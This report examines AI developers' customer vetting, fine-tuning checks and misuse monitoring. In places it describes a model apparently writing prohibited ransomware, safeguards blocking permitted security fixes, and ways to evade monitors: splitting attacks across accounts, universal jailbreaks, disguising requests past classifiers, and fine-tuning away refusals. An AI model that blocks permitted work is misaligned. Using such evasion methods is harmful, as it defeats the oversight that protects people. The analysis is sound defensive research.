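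OpenAI asks more of the institution than of the individual scientist. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an applicant's research purpose must fit the institution's mission, and the institution must name someone to watch for insider threats. The institution must also report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. These terms suit biology because the most likely problem in an approved laboratory may be one employee acting for private reasons. OpenAI runs a separate programme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI considers these institutions' biosafety and security controls before giving them more detailed answers, and still blocks help with weapons.

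Many customers buy these models from a cloud company rather than from the developer. Anthropic still checks these customers itself for its cyber programme. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft must prove that they control their cloud account and then make the same application to Anthropic as everyone else. Ordinary access can require much less. For a new Google Cloud account with free credit, the only requirement that the identity company Okta mentions is a payment card, which shows that a bank once checked someone's identity but not that the same person is using the account.

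Screening is harder when customers have customers of their own, because a security firm might pass every check and then let anyone query the model through its product. OpenAI bans approved users from passing Daybreak on to outsiders and directs firms with such plans to a partner programme. Anthropic lets firms serve outsiders in some ways, but approves each service or product separately. A firm's own staff may use Claude to do security work for clients, who receive only finished reports or patched code. Anthropic has also begun to consider defensive products whose users can't give the model instructions, but it doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model.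 Anthropic doesn't need to know who a screened firm's customers are if they can't steer the model.

### Fraudulent accounts and resold access

The best-documented failure of screening involved competitors who wanted to copy Claude. On 23 February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It counted over 16 million exchanges:

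| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, data analysis and computer use |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers and politically sensitive questions |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach without attracting attention. But usage was uneven. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged thousands of exchanges each.

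According to Anthropic, the developers went through commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. Fraudsters most often set up accounts through Anthropic's programs for education, security research and start-ups, so the company tightened verification for all three.

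These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused developers and used the figures to argue for tighter US controls on chip exports. Outsiders can't check them without the company's records. Anthropic did describe its evidence, which included network addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity.

A strict identity check would have made this much harder. OpenAI currently limits each person to one account or organisation, so a network of 20,000 verified accounts would need documents from 20,000 people, or very good forgeries. But the limit protects only the products that require verification. It also does little against an attacker who needs only one account, so identity checks are better suited to stopping mass copying than to stopping a lone criminal.

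Resale also happens on a smaller scale. Okta found more than half a dozen services offering access to well-known models on underground forums and messaging platforms, in a market where typical discounts are 70 to 90%. Two had fewer than a thousand users each. Some services relied on free credits for new accounts or start-ups. Buyers wanted a low price, access from a country the developer doesn't serve, or anonymity. Because the reseller passes on the buyers' requests, the developer may see only the reseller's accounts, and checking those accounts reveals nothing about the buyers.

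Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. Customers' software identifies itself to an API with a key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. Anthropic has limited these keys to seven days in the lowest tier of its cyber programme, and will stop accepting them in that tier from 15 December 2026. Okta recommends short-lived credentials and passkeys at sign-up, and reports that it hasn't yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells such products, and fraudsters have little reason to use passkeys while so many services don't require them.

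Companies can also make mistakes when checking customers. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue, removed the affected individuals' access and told them to apply again under its current requirements. It apologised, but did not say in its notice how many accounts were affected or what the fault was. If the fault let unqualified people in, the number would matter to the public as well as to the people who lost access.

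Approved customers can also get access to more than the company intended. The practitioner who wrote about banking checks in April joined Anthropic's programme and then published a screenshot of Claude Code apparently writing ransomware, which the programme prohibits. The screenshot doesn't show that the ransomware would have worked, and Anthropic has since rebuilt the programme, but the case does suggest that a company should block prohibited activity where it can rather than rely on an approved user's promise.

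Anthropic cut off researchers who had hidden their location and the purpose of their work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. A better identity check might have exposed their location, but their purpose would have been harder to find out because they really were scientists and individual requests in biology can look legitimate.

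OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect the extra information to prevent all misuse, and it relies on the checks in combination with its other safeguards. That is reasonable, but outsiders have little evidence for judging how much the checks contribute. On their help pages, OpenAI and Anthropic explain their application rules at length but do not say how many applicants they refuse or how many approved users they later remove.

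### Privacy, exclusion and surveillance

People tell chatbots about their health, their politics and their employers. Once a user has shown a passport, a company can connect those conversations to a legal name. Someone investigating a powerful organisation or living under a repressive government may reasonably decide not to ask a chatbot sensitive questions.

Anthropic says it collects only the data it needs, uses it solely to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and doesn't train models on it. Persona holds the ID and selfie, while Anthropic decides how long they are kept and can view the records when necessary, such as to review an appeal. Someone who broke into Anthropic's systems would therefore not find a store of passport photos, but a breach at Persona could still expose users' IDs and selfies.

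ID images collected for checks can be exposed in a breach. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at one of its suppliers might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, who had sent them in to appeal decisions about their age. Such a leak is harder to fix than a stolen password because users can't change their faces. Deleting images soon after a check would reduce the damage from a breach, though it would also make appeals harder and might let a banned person return.

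Anthropic also makes an exception for valid legal requests. A government that wanted to know who had asked about a certain subject would find a verified account more useful than an anonymous one. The objection becomes more serious as checks spread from a few professional tools to ordinary chat, and Anthropic's wording about integrity checks is broad enough to allow that. A company could answer the objection by listing the situations in which it asks for ID and reporting how often each arises.

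The rules also exclude people who have done nothing wrong, such as those who have lost their documents or have only a digital ID, which neither company accepts. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak to people under 18 or in some regions. Its support staff can't override a failed check or explain why it failed. But Anthropic lets a user who has failed several times ask a person to review the case.

Organisations can fail the checks for reasons beyond their control. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists factors the company considers, including the legal environment in which an applicant operates, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each new applicant together with the US government, while existing members of Project Glasswing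 keep their place without a new review for current models. An honest foreign electricity company could therefore be refused access because of its location. This has a security reason, but it leaves some of the world's critical systems with weaker defensive tools than others.

The main argument for screening is that the alternatives would exclude more people. Without screening, a company can't tell defenders from attackers, so it must either block risky work for everyone or allow it for everyone. Unverified customers can also still use Anthropic's public models to review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. The argument for screening is convincing for exploit writing or advanced biology, where few people need access and the possible harm is large, but weak for everyday conversation, where millions of people would lose some privacy to a passport check that prevented little harm.

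### Checking customers of cloud computing

Identity checks on chatbot accounts don't cover someone who rents computers to train or run a model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes that the US government require cloud companies to check these customers. The companies would keep records and report high-risk customers, and the government would set a threshold of computing power meant to catch developers of frontier models without affecting everyone else. The paper presents this as more flexible than restricting chip sales, because a cloud company can limit or cut off a customer's computing at any time, while chips are hard to take back once sold.

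The threshold also limits how much the scheme could reduce misuse. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that it would be hard to hide from the provider, but a criminal who rents a few servers to run an existing open-weight model would probably fall far below the threshold.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an executive order from January 2021, and the reporting requirement on another from October 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final, but left the 2021 order in place.

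## Are customers who fine-tune a model checked more closely?

Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service, so customers can train a model without renting computers and running the training themselves. The 2023 survey had no question about whether these customers need closer checks. Providers that describe any checks mostly examine the training data and the finished model, not the customer. Most of these providers don't appear to sell fine-tuning on the strongest models.

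### What a fine-tuning service does

To fine-tune a model, a customer prepares a file of examples, each pairing a request with the answer the customer wants. A retailer might upload past complaints, each with the category its staff gave it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50, while Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. The customer chooses a base model and starts the job, and the provider trains a private copy of that model to answer more like the examples. The customer's software then sends requests to the copy through the API, as it would to the original.

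Fine-tuning often doesn't create a full copy of the model. Google Cloud describes a cheaper method that trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, and combines them with the original model. Whether the customer tunes a full copy or an adapter, the provider keeps the weights and controls the tuned model.

Providers also sell two other kinds of training. In preference tuning, the customer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one in each pair. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies problems and a grader that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

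### Why training is a separate risk

A chat model refuses harmful requests largely because its developer trained it to, and further training can undo some of that training. Qi and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). A policy brief on the work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (2024) reported that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's public service, for less than $0.20, was enough to compromise its safeguards. The tuned model complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including for malware and hate speech.

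The researchers also found that ordinary, harmless datasets weakened refusals, though less severely. Customer screening is not meant to address this kind of risk. A hospital could pass every check on its identity and purpose, upload only clinical questions, and still end up with a model that gives dangerous answers. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) thought that most well-intentioned developers were probably unaware of the problem.

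It has not gone away. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), from September, studies the collapse of refusals after training on data with no harmful content and no examples of refusal. It uses a common measure, the attack success rate:

attack success rate = unsafe answers / harmful requests tested

The rate of harmful responses is close to zero for a model well trained for safety. Researchers disagree about why it rises after fine-tuning on harmless data. Some blame a few unusual examples in the data, and others blame training settings that change the model too aggressively. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the model's output side that steers it towards refusal, which would also explain why safety can recover. If that is right, providers might eventually be able to repair a tuned model instead of rejecting it.

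The damage to safety varies widely, even among models fine-tuned for the same field. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared medical versions of open-weight models with the originals on high-risk medical questions. On a measure of unsafe answers, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.6, while one medical version, UltraMedical, scored 61.2 and another scored 4.8.

Two months earlier, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) had found nearly the opposite about UltraMedical. It reported that UltraMedical's training consistently improved safety, while three other medical model families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) became less safe. One study was about medical advice and the other about instructions to a robot, and they may not have tested the same UltraMedical models.

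Differences in measurement could also explain some of the disagreement. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the choice of safety test and grader. Tuned models sometimes respond to safety tests with incoherent text, which automated graders grade unreliably. A provider therefore can't assume that a new model is safe because the customer has good intentions or a similar model tested as safe. It has to test each tuned model, preferably with more than one test.

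### Checks before and after training

A provider can intervene at four points: when it decides who may fine-tune, when the customer uploads data, when training ends, and when people start using the fine-tuned model.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has the clearest restriction on who may fine-tune. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the method is generally available for o4-mini, an older reasoning model, but is by invitation only for GPT-5, and interested customers must contact their Microsoft account team. The guide gives no criteria for an invitation, so Microsoft may be choosing trustworthy customers or commercially valuable ones. The jobs can be expensive, and the service automatically pauses any that reach $5,000.

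OpenAI also restricts access, but according to how customers have used the product. Under its published timeline, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start after 7 May 2026. On 2 July OpenAI also excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new job through the self-serve platform. OpenAI is closing a product rather than screening its users, so a malicious customer who was already using a tuned model would keep access until that date, while an honest newcomer would get none.

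Google's overview of its tuning methods doesn't mention vetting customers. Neither does *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, a guide to Amazon's cloud service that offers models from several developers. Both are technical guides, and either company may run checks that it doesn't describe there.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* gives the fullest account of reviewing training data. It describes an automatic review for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the review finds harmful content above a set severity, the fine-tuning job fails, and Microsoft names the categories responsible and doesn't charge for the job. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have configured their own content filters.

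Developers' complaints are evidence that OpenAI also reviews customers' data in practice. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer insisted that a file OpenAI had rejected as unsafe was clean and complied with the rules. Another objected that OpenAI could block a dataset a month after the customer had put time and money into it. Outsiders can't tell whether those files were harmless.

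Researchers have shown that data review alone is insufficient, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes.

Testing the finished model is more direct. OpenAI tests each one in 13 categories, such as harassment, self-harm instructions and sexual content involving minors. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model, checks for the same four categories of harmful content as in the training data, and blocks the model if it produces such content too often. Neither company's guide gives the failure rate at which a model is blocked.

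These tests are also sometimes wrong. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that a model trained to plan data analysis had failed OpenAI's test. The developer then reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same data and settings, and it failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again. A mistaken failure is especially frustrating for customers because nothing in their training data needs fixing.

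The tests' coverage is a bigger weakness. Most of OpenAI's 13 categories concern hate, harassment, self-harm, sex and violence. One covers instructions for illegal acts and could include help with weapons or malware, but OpenAI's example is shoplifting. None of Microsoft's four categories explicitly covers cyberattacks or biological weapons, the dangers that led companies to restrict releases and set up trusted-access programmes in 2026. A pass is therefore weak evidence about the most severe risks. This matters less for a model from early 2025 than it would for a Mythos-class model.

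Google leaves testing to the customer. Its instructions for supervised tuning include an optional evaluation in which the customer chooses what to measure, and the sample code measures fluency. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* states that the service deploys a tuned model after a successful job, and doesn't mention a safety test in between.

After deployment, a provider can monitor a tuned model like any other on its servers. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how OpenAI sorts requests by risk, warns organisations that repeatedly send dangerous ones and eventually cuts them off. But OpenAI introduced that process with GPT-5, and the models it lists for fine-tuning are older, so the process may not cover them. The guide also says that OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but this may refer only to the test after training.

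Google's monitoring has a different gap. In a 2025 description, Google Cloud reserved the right to suspend customers for abuse, but said it did not log prompts from customers with invoiced accounts to look for it. Large businesses often pay by invoice, so Google may have had the fewest records on some of the customers best able to fine-tune a model.

The table shows the pre-deployment checks that each company describes in its fine-tuning guides. The information on OpenAI's data review comes from developers' reports.

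| Provider | Limit on who may fine-tune | Review of training data | Safety test of the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | Yes | Yes, in 13 categories |
| Microsoft Azure | Invitation only for GPT-5 | Yes, in four categories | Yes, in the same four |
| Google Cloud | None described | None described | Optional, and the customer chooses the measures |
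| Amazon Bedrock | None described | None described | None described |

Microsoft names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 in its account of its data review and model test. This account is good evidence for those models, but it doesn't establish that Microsoft runs the same checks on GPT-5, where they are needed more.

### Which models can customers fine-tune?

All these checks mostly protect older or smaller models:

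| Where the customer fine-tunes | Newest models known to be open to it | Newer models from the same developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family | GPT-5 and GPT-6 families |
| Microsoft Azure | GPT-5, by invitation | GPT-6 family |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Amazon Bedrock (Claude models) | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos |

Amazon Bedrock has the widest gap between the models it serves and the models customers can fine-tune. AWS's *Models at a glance* lists Fable 5.1 and Mythos among the models on Bedrock, but the only Claude model on Bedrock's fine-tuning list is a version of Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024. Customers can also fine-tune several of Amazon's own Nova models there, including Nova 2 Lite.

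OpenAI's fine-tuning service will end soon. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tuned one on the last possible day would normally have about a week to use it. GPT-5, for which Microsoft requires an invitation, is due to be removed from OpenAI's own API earlier, on 11 December 2026.

Google, by contrast, is opening newer models to fine-tuning. Its API for developers had no tunable model after May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, but its cloud platform kept the service. Google opened supervised tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash there as a preview in mid-2026 and made tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The Flash models are not Google's strongest, but they are far newer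 than anything OpenAI lets its customers train. Of the four services, Google's offers the most recent model, but Google describes fewer safety checks than OpenAI or Microsoft.

Cloud companies also fine-tune open-weight models for their customers. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers Google's Gemma 4, among others. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced support for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. Both documents describe the available models and methods rather than safety. Strict checks would achieve less here, because a rejected customer could download the same weights and train them elsewhere.

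Companies have mostly withheld fine-tuning for their strongest models instead of screening the customers who want it. Microsoft's invitations to fine-tune GPT-5 come closest to screening, but Microsoft hasn't published its criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether it is screening customers or making a sales decision.

Withholding fine-tuning stops customers from using the service to train away a model's refusals, whatever the company's motive. But OpenAI's timeline gives no safety reason for the closure, and there are ordinary commercial ones. Newer models may need less customisation, and maintaining thousands of private copies costs money. A company that withdrew the service for such reasons could bring it back for similar ones. The closure also creates a safety risk, since a business that still wants a customised model may turn to an open-weight one and tune it where nobody else tests the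 result.

If companies open their strongest models to fine-tuning, their current rules will be inconsistent. A security firm that wants fewer refusals from Mythos must prove its identity, describe its work and accept monitoring. Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's refusals, yet none of the four companies' tuning guides requires comparable evidence from customers. A sensible minimum would be to require the same vetting for fine-tuning a model as for using it with relaxed safeguards, and to test the tuned model for the abilities that led the company to restrict the original.

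## How do companies detect misuse?

Identity checks and safety tests happen before customers use a model. After that, the provider has to judge from customers' requests and the model's answers whether any of them are doing harm. Nearly all requests are innocent, and harmful ones often resemble them. Companies therefore run cheap checks on everything and save the expensive ones, especially review by staff, for whatever looks suspicious.

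### One request through the layers

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in a bank's software and combine them into a working attack. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes most of the checks this request would go through.

The first safeguard is the model's training, which should make it refuse harmful requests. If the model starts to help anyway, an activation classifier may catch it. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each piece of text, and certain patterns in them tend to come before harmful answers. When the classifier detects such a pattern, the system stops showing the user new text while a separate check examines the answer, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI runs this check only for higher-risk uses.

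Every conversation also goes through a two-tier monitor. First, a fast classifier checks whether the text has anything to do with biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained on OpenAI's safety rules matches the answer to a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

OpenAI uses the same design against biological weapons as against hacking. In biology, the monitor is stricter than the model's own refusals and also blocks some help with dual-use laboratory work, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. Vetted organisations can apply for an exemption. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, a blocked answer triggers an automated review, and staff look at the case when needed.

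The request about the bank would also count against the account. Once an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may examine it more deeply, first with software and sometimes with staff. Repeated attempts to chain exploits are one of its warning signs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher-risk, and that the monitors use more context for those accounts. A business may have thousands of users behind one account, so OpenAI lets it attach an identifier to each user's requests. OpenAI can then act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

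Investigators can also compare accounts and follow outside leads, as Anthropic did when it traced the networks that were copying Claude. For child abuse material, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) mentions a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

Anthropic's layers are similar. According to its *Building safeguards for Claude*, the classifiers are Claude models instructed or fine-tuned to detect particular violations, and staff review some of the results. Cases from Anthropic's investigators in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) include a network of fake dating apps built to defraud people and surveillance systems for identifying dissidents. Much of the code for a fake dating app is probably the same as for a real one, so a filter that checks one request at a time has little evidence of the fraud.

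### Prohibited and dual-use requests

Anthropic blocks two kinds of cybersecurity requests by default: prohibited uses and high-risk dual uses. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* defines prohibited uses as those that are almost always malicious and have little or no value for defence, such as writing ransomware. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability, can also help defenders. The Cyber Verification Program lifts only the blocks on dual uses.

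Approved users also get closer supervision. By default, the programme requires that people be able to review the automated flags on an approved account, so Anthropic could not offer it to most Amazon Bedrock customers in October. The added supervision is reasonable because the filters no longer stop these users from doing risky work.

The filters sometimes also interrupt work that Anthropic allows everyone to do, such as finding and fixing flaws in their own code. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product they were building. It found a problem that could be fixed in one line, and then the safeguards interrupted the work. Under Anthropic's rules, this was probably a false alarm. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken the rules, which matters if blocks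 also count towards an account's risk score.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra with default settings completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates that a flaw is real. OpenAI reports that it completed 92% with the relaxed safeguards of Daybreak Blue. These programs are dual-use because defenders also need them to decide which flaws to fix first. Honest researchers without approval therefore lose nearly all of Astra's help in writing them.

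### Attacks in harmless-looking pieces

A real-time filter can prevent harm because it acts before the user has the full answer, but it has to work within moments and usually with only one conversation. Later analysis can take hours and draw on thousands of conversations, but by then the user already has the answers.

The difference matters most when someone divides an attack into parts. The attacker uses one account to request a program that lists the machines on a network, another to request one that tests passwords, and a third to request one that compresses and uploads files. System administrators request all of these too. A stricter filter would block more administrators without identifying the attacker, because only the combination of requests is evidence of an attack. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users combining individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts,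 products and tools.

To find such a combination, a company needs some record of the requests and a way to connect them, such as a shared payment card, similar wording or the same target. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that in November 2026 Anthropic began a public test of a system that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

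Long attacks also give the defender more chances. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that an AI model adds meaningfully to a cyberattack only over dozens or hundreds of exchanges. Suppose a monitor has just a 5% chance of noticing each harmful step. The chance that an attacker completes 100 steps unnoticed is then:

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

This calculation assumes that each step carries a separate risk of detection. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, one that works on many requests without being redesigned, can use it at every step, and the monitor may then miss every step for the same reason. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and gives less priority to those that work for a single task. An attack may also go undetected if each step is harmless on its own, because the chance of noticing any one step could be close to zero.

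### A billion conversations a day

As with checks on applicants, even an excellent filter produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Assume that a company handles a billion conversations a day, that one in a million is harmful, and that its classifier catches 99% of harmful conversations while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. There are 1,000 harmful conversations, and the classifier catches 990. It also flags about a million harmless ones. The chance that a flagged conversation is really harmful is:

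990 / (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.1%

A second filter of the same quality would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. It would keep 99% of the 990 true alarms, or about 980, but only 0.1% of the false ones, or about 1,000, so about half of the remaining alarms would be real. The table also shows how many staff would be needed to check every alarm, assuming each check takes five minutes and reviewers work eight hours a day.

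| Filters | Harmful conversations found | False alarms | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | 1,000,000 | 10,400 |
| Two, independent | 980 | 1,000 | 21 |
| Two, where a tenth of the first filter's false alarms also trigger the second | 980 | 100,000 | 1,050 |

The last row is closer to real life, though the share of one tenth is invented. Almost any filter will flag a nurse who asks about lethal doses or a security student who asks how a virus spreads, because harmful requests involve the same subjects. Companies also tend to train their filters on similar examples, so the filters make the same mistakes.

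OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 suggest how far from independent two checks can be. OpenAI tested its monitor on difficult cases, some from real traffic, some from its investigators and some synthetic. It reports how many the monitor caught from the prompt, from the answer and overall:

| Subject | Caught from the prompt | Caught from the answer | Caught overall | Expected if the two were independent |
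|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The last column is the product of the two miss rates. For example, in cybersecurity the prompt check missed 25.1% of cases and the answer check missed 20.2%, so if the checks were independent, both would have missed only about 5%. In fact, both missed 19.4%. This comparison assumes that OpenAI ran both checks on the same cases and counted a case as caught if either check flagged it. If so, adding the prompt check in cybersecurity raised the share of cases caught by less than one percentage point over checking the answers alone.

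Companies try to make their safeguards fail in different ways. In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Anthropic's researchers found that an activation classifier and a text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did, and that the mixed pair stopped more attacks.

Scoring whole accounts helps with false alarms too. At the rate above, an honest user with 100 conversations has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm but only about a 0.015% chance of three or more, so three alarms are much stronger evidence of misuse than one. This also assumes that false alarms are independent, but a professional penetration tester may set off alarms every day. OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts a "coarse tool" for dual-use work and points defenders to its trusted-access programmes. Those programmes make monitoring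 more accurate by removing many of the honest users who look most like attackers.

### What better filters cost

Anthropic has published the clearest record of how its filters improved. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. One classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer. Attackers could get past them by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt.

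Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that examines the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then added a probe, a very small classifier that needs little extra compute because it reads activations the model has already computed. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger text classifier, and the final score combines the two.

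The researchers paid people to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Extra computing, first version = 100 | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
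| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both reading text | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most solid result. If the first version added roughly a quarter to the computing bill, the last would add less than 1%, so expense is no longer a good reason to leave traffic unchecked. Refusals fell less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues set their refusal rate of 0.05% against the original paper's 0.38%, but in their own comparison the older design's rate was only 0.073%.

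The security gain is likely but uncertain. Testers found one high-risk attack on the final version in about 1,700 hours, but with only one attack found, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to over five times the observed rate. The top of that range is above the rate for the first version. None of the attacks answered all eight questions in the required detail. No attack in the paid testing of the two-stage version did so either, but expert testers outside that programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

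A jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that disguised the text. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive worse advice than an honest user, though the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

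Google DeepMind has put similar probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design. The system allows a request if the probe's score is very low and flags it if the score is very high. A full language model classifies only the uncertain cases in between, about 8% in one setting. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much.

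Kramár and colleagues at Google had particular trouble with long prompts, because a probe that averages its scores over a whole document can miss one harmful paragraph among hundreds of harmless ones. A design that uses the highest-scoring pieces of text instead of the average worked better. But they studied only prompts, not answers, and their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

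The developer Reflection AI tested a probe on longer tasks, in which a model takes many steps using software tools. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) divided each task record into chunks and labelled each chunk separately. A probe can then learn that no further action is needed when the model refuses a harmful request, but that action is needed if it gives harmful help twenty steps later. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. Running the probe on an extra processor reduced the main model's output by only 0.6%.

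Reflection AI set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged up to 5% of harmless records. It chose difficult records, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower, but at 5%, a billion conversations a day would produce 50 million false alarms. Language models produced the labels, so the 93.1% measures agreement with a slower automated judge, which may make mistakes. In a replay of attacks on its model, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But Alfano and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point before the answer ended, by which time a user might already have read the useful part.

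None of these results shows which company has the best monitoring. Anthropic tested questions about weapons, Google tested single prompts and longer conversations about cyberattacks, and Reflection AI tested steps in a task. Each company also chose its own difficult cases. OpenAI reports detection rates for GPT-5.6 without a matching false-alarm rate, but a monitor could detect all misuse simply by flagging every request. A useful standard would have companies report both rates on the same outside test, along with the share of real traffic they block.

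### What outside testers found

OpenAI has let several outside groups attack its filters. Four private firms tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability. OpenAI worked on fixes for the specific attacks, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

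Criminals would probably need longer than the institute did, because they can't see the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, the monitor's reasoning or immediate feedback on what the classifiers have flagged. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that an absence of known jailbreaks is strong evidence of security, particularly when an attacker has months and a financial motive.

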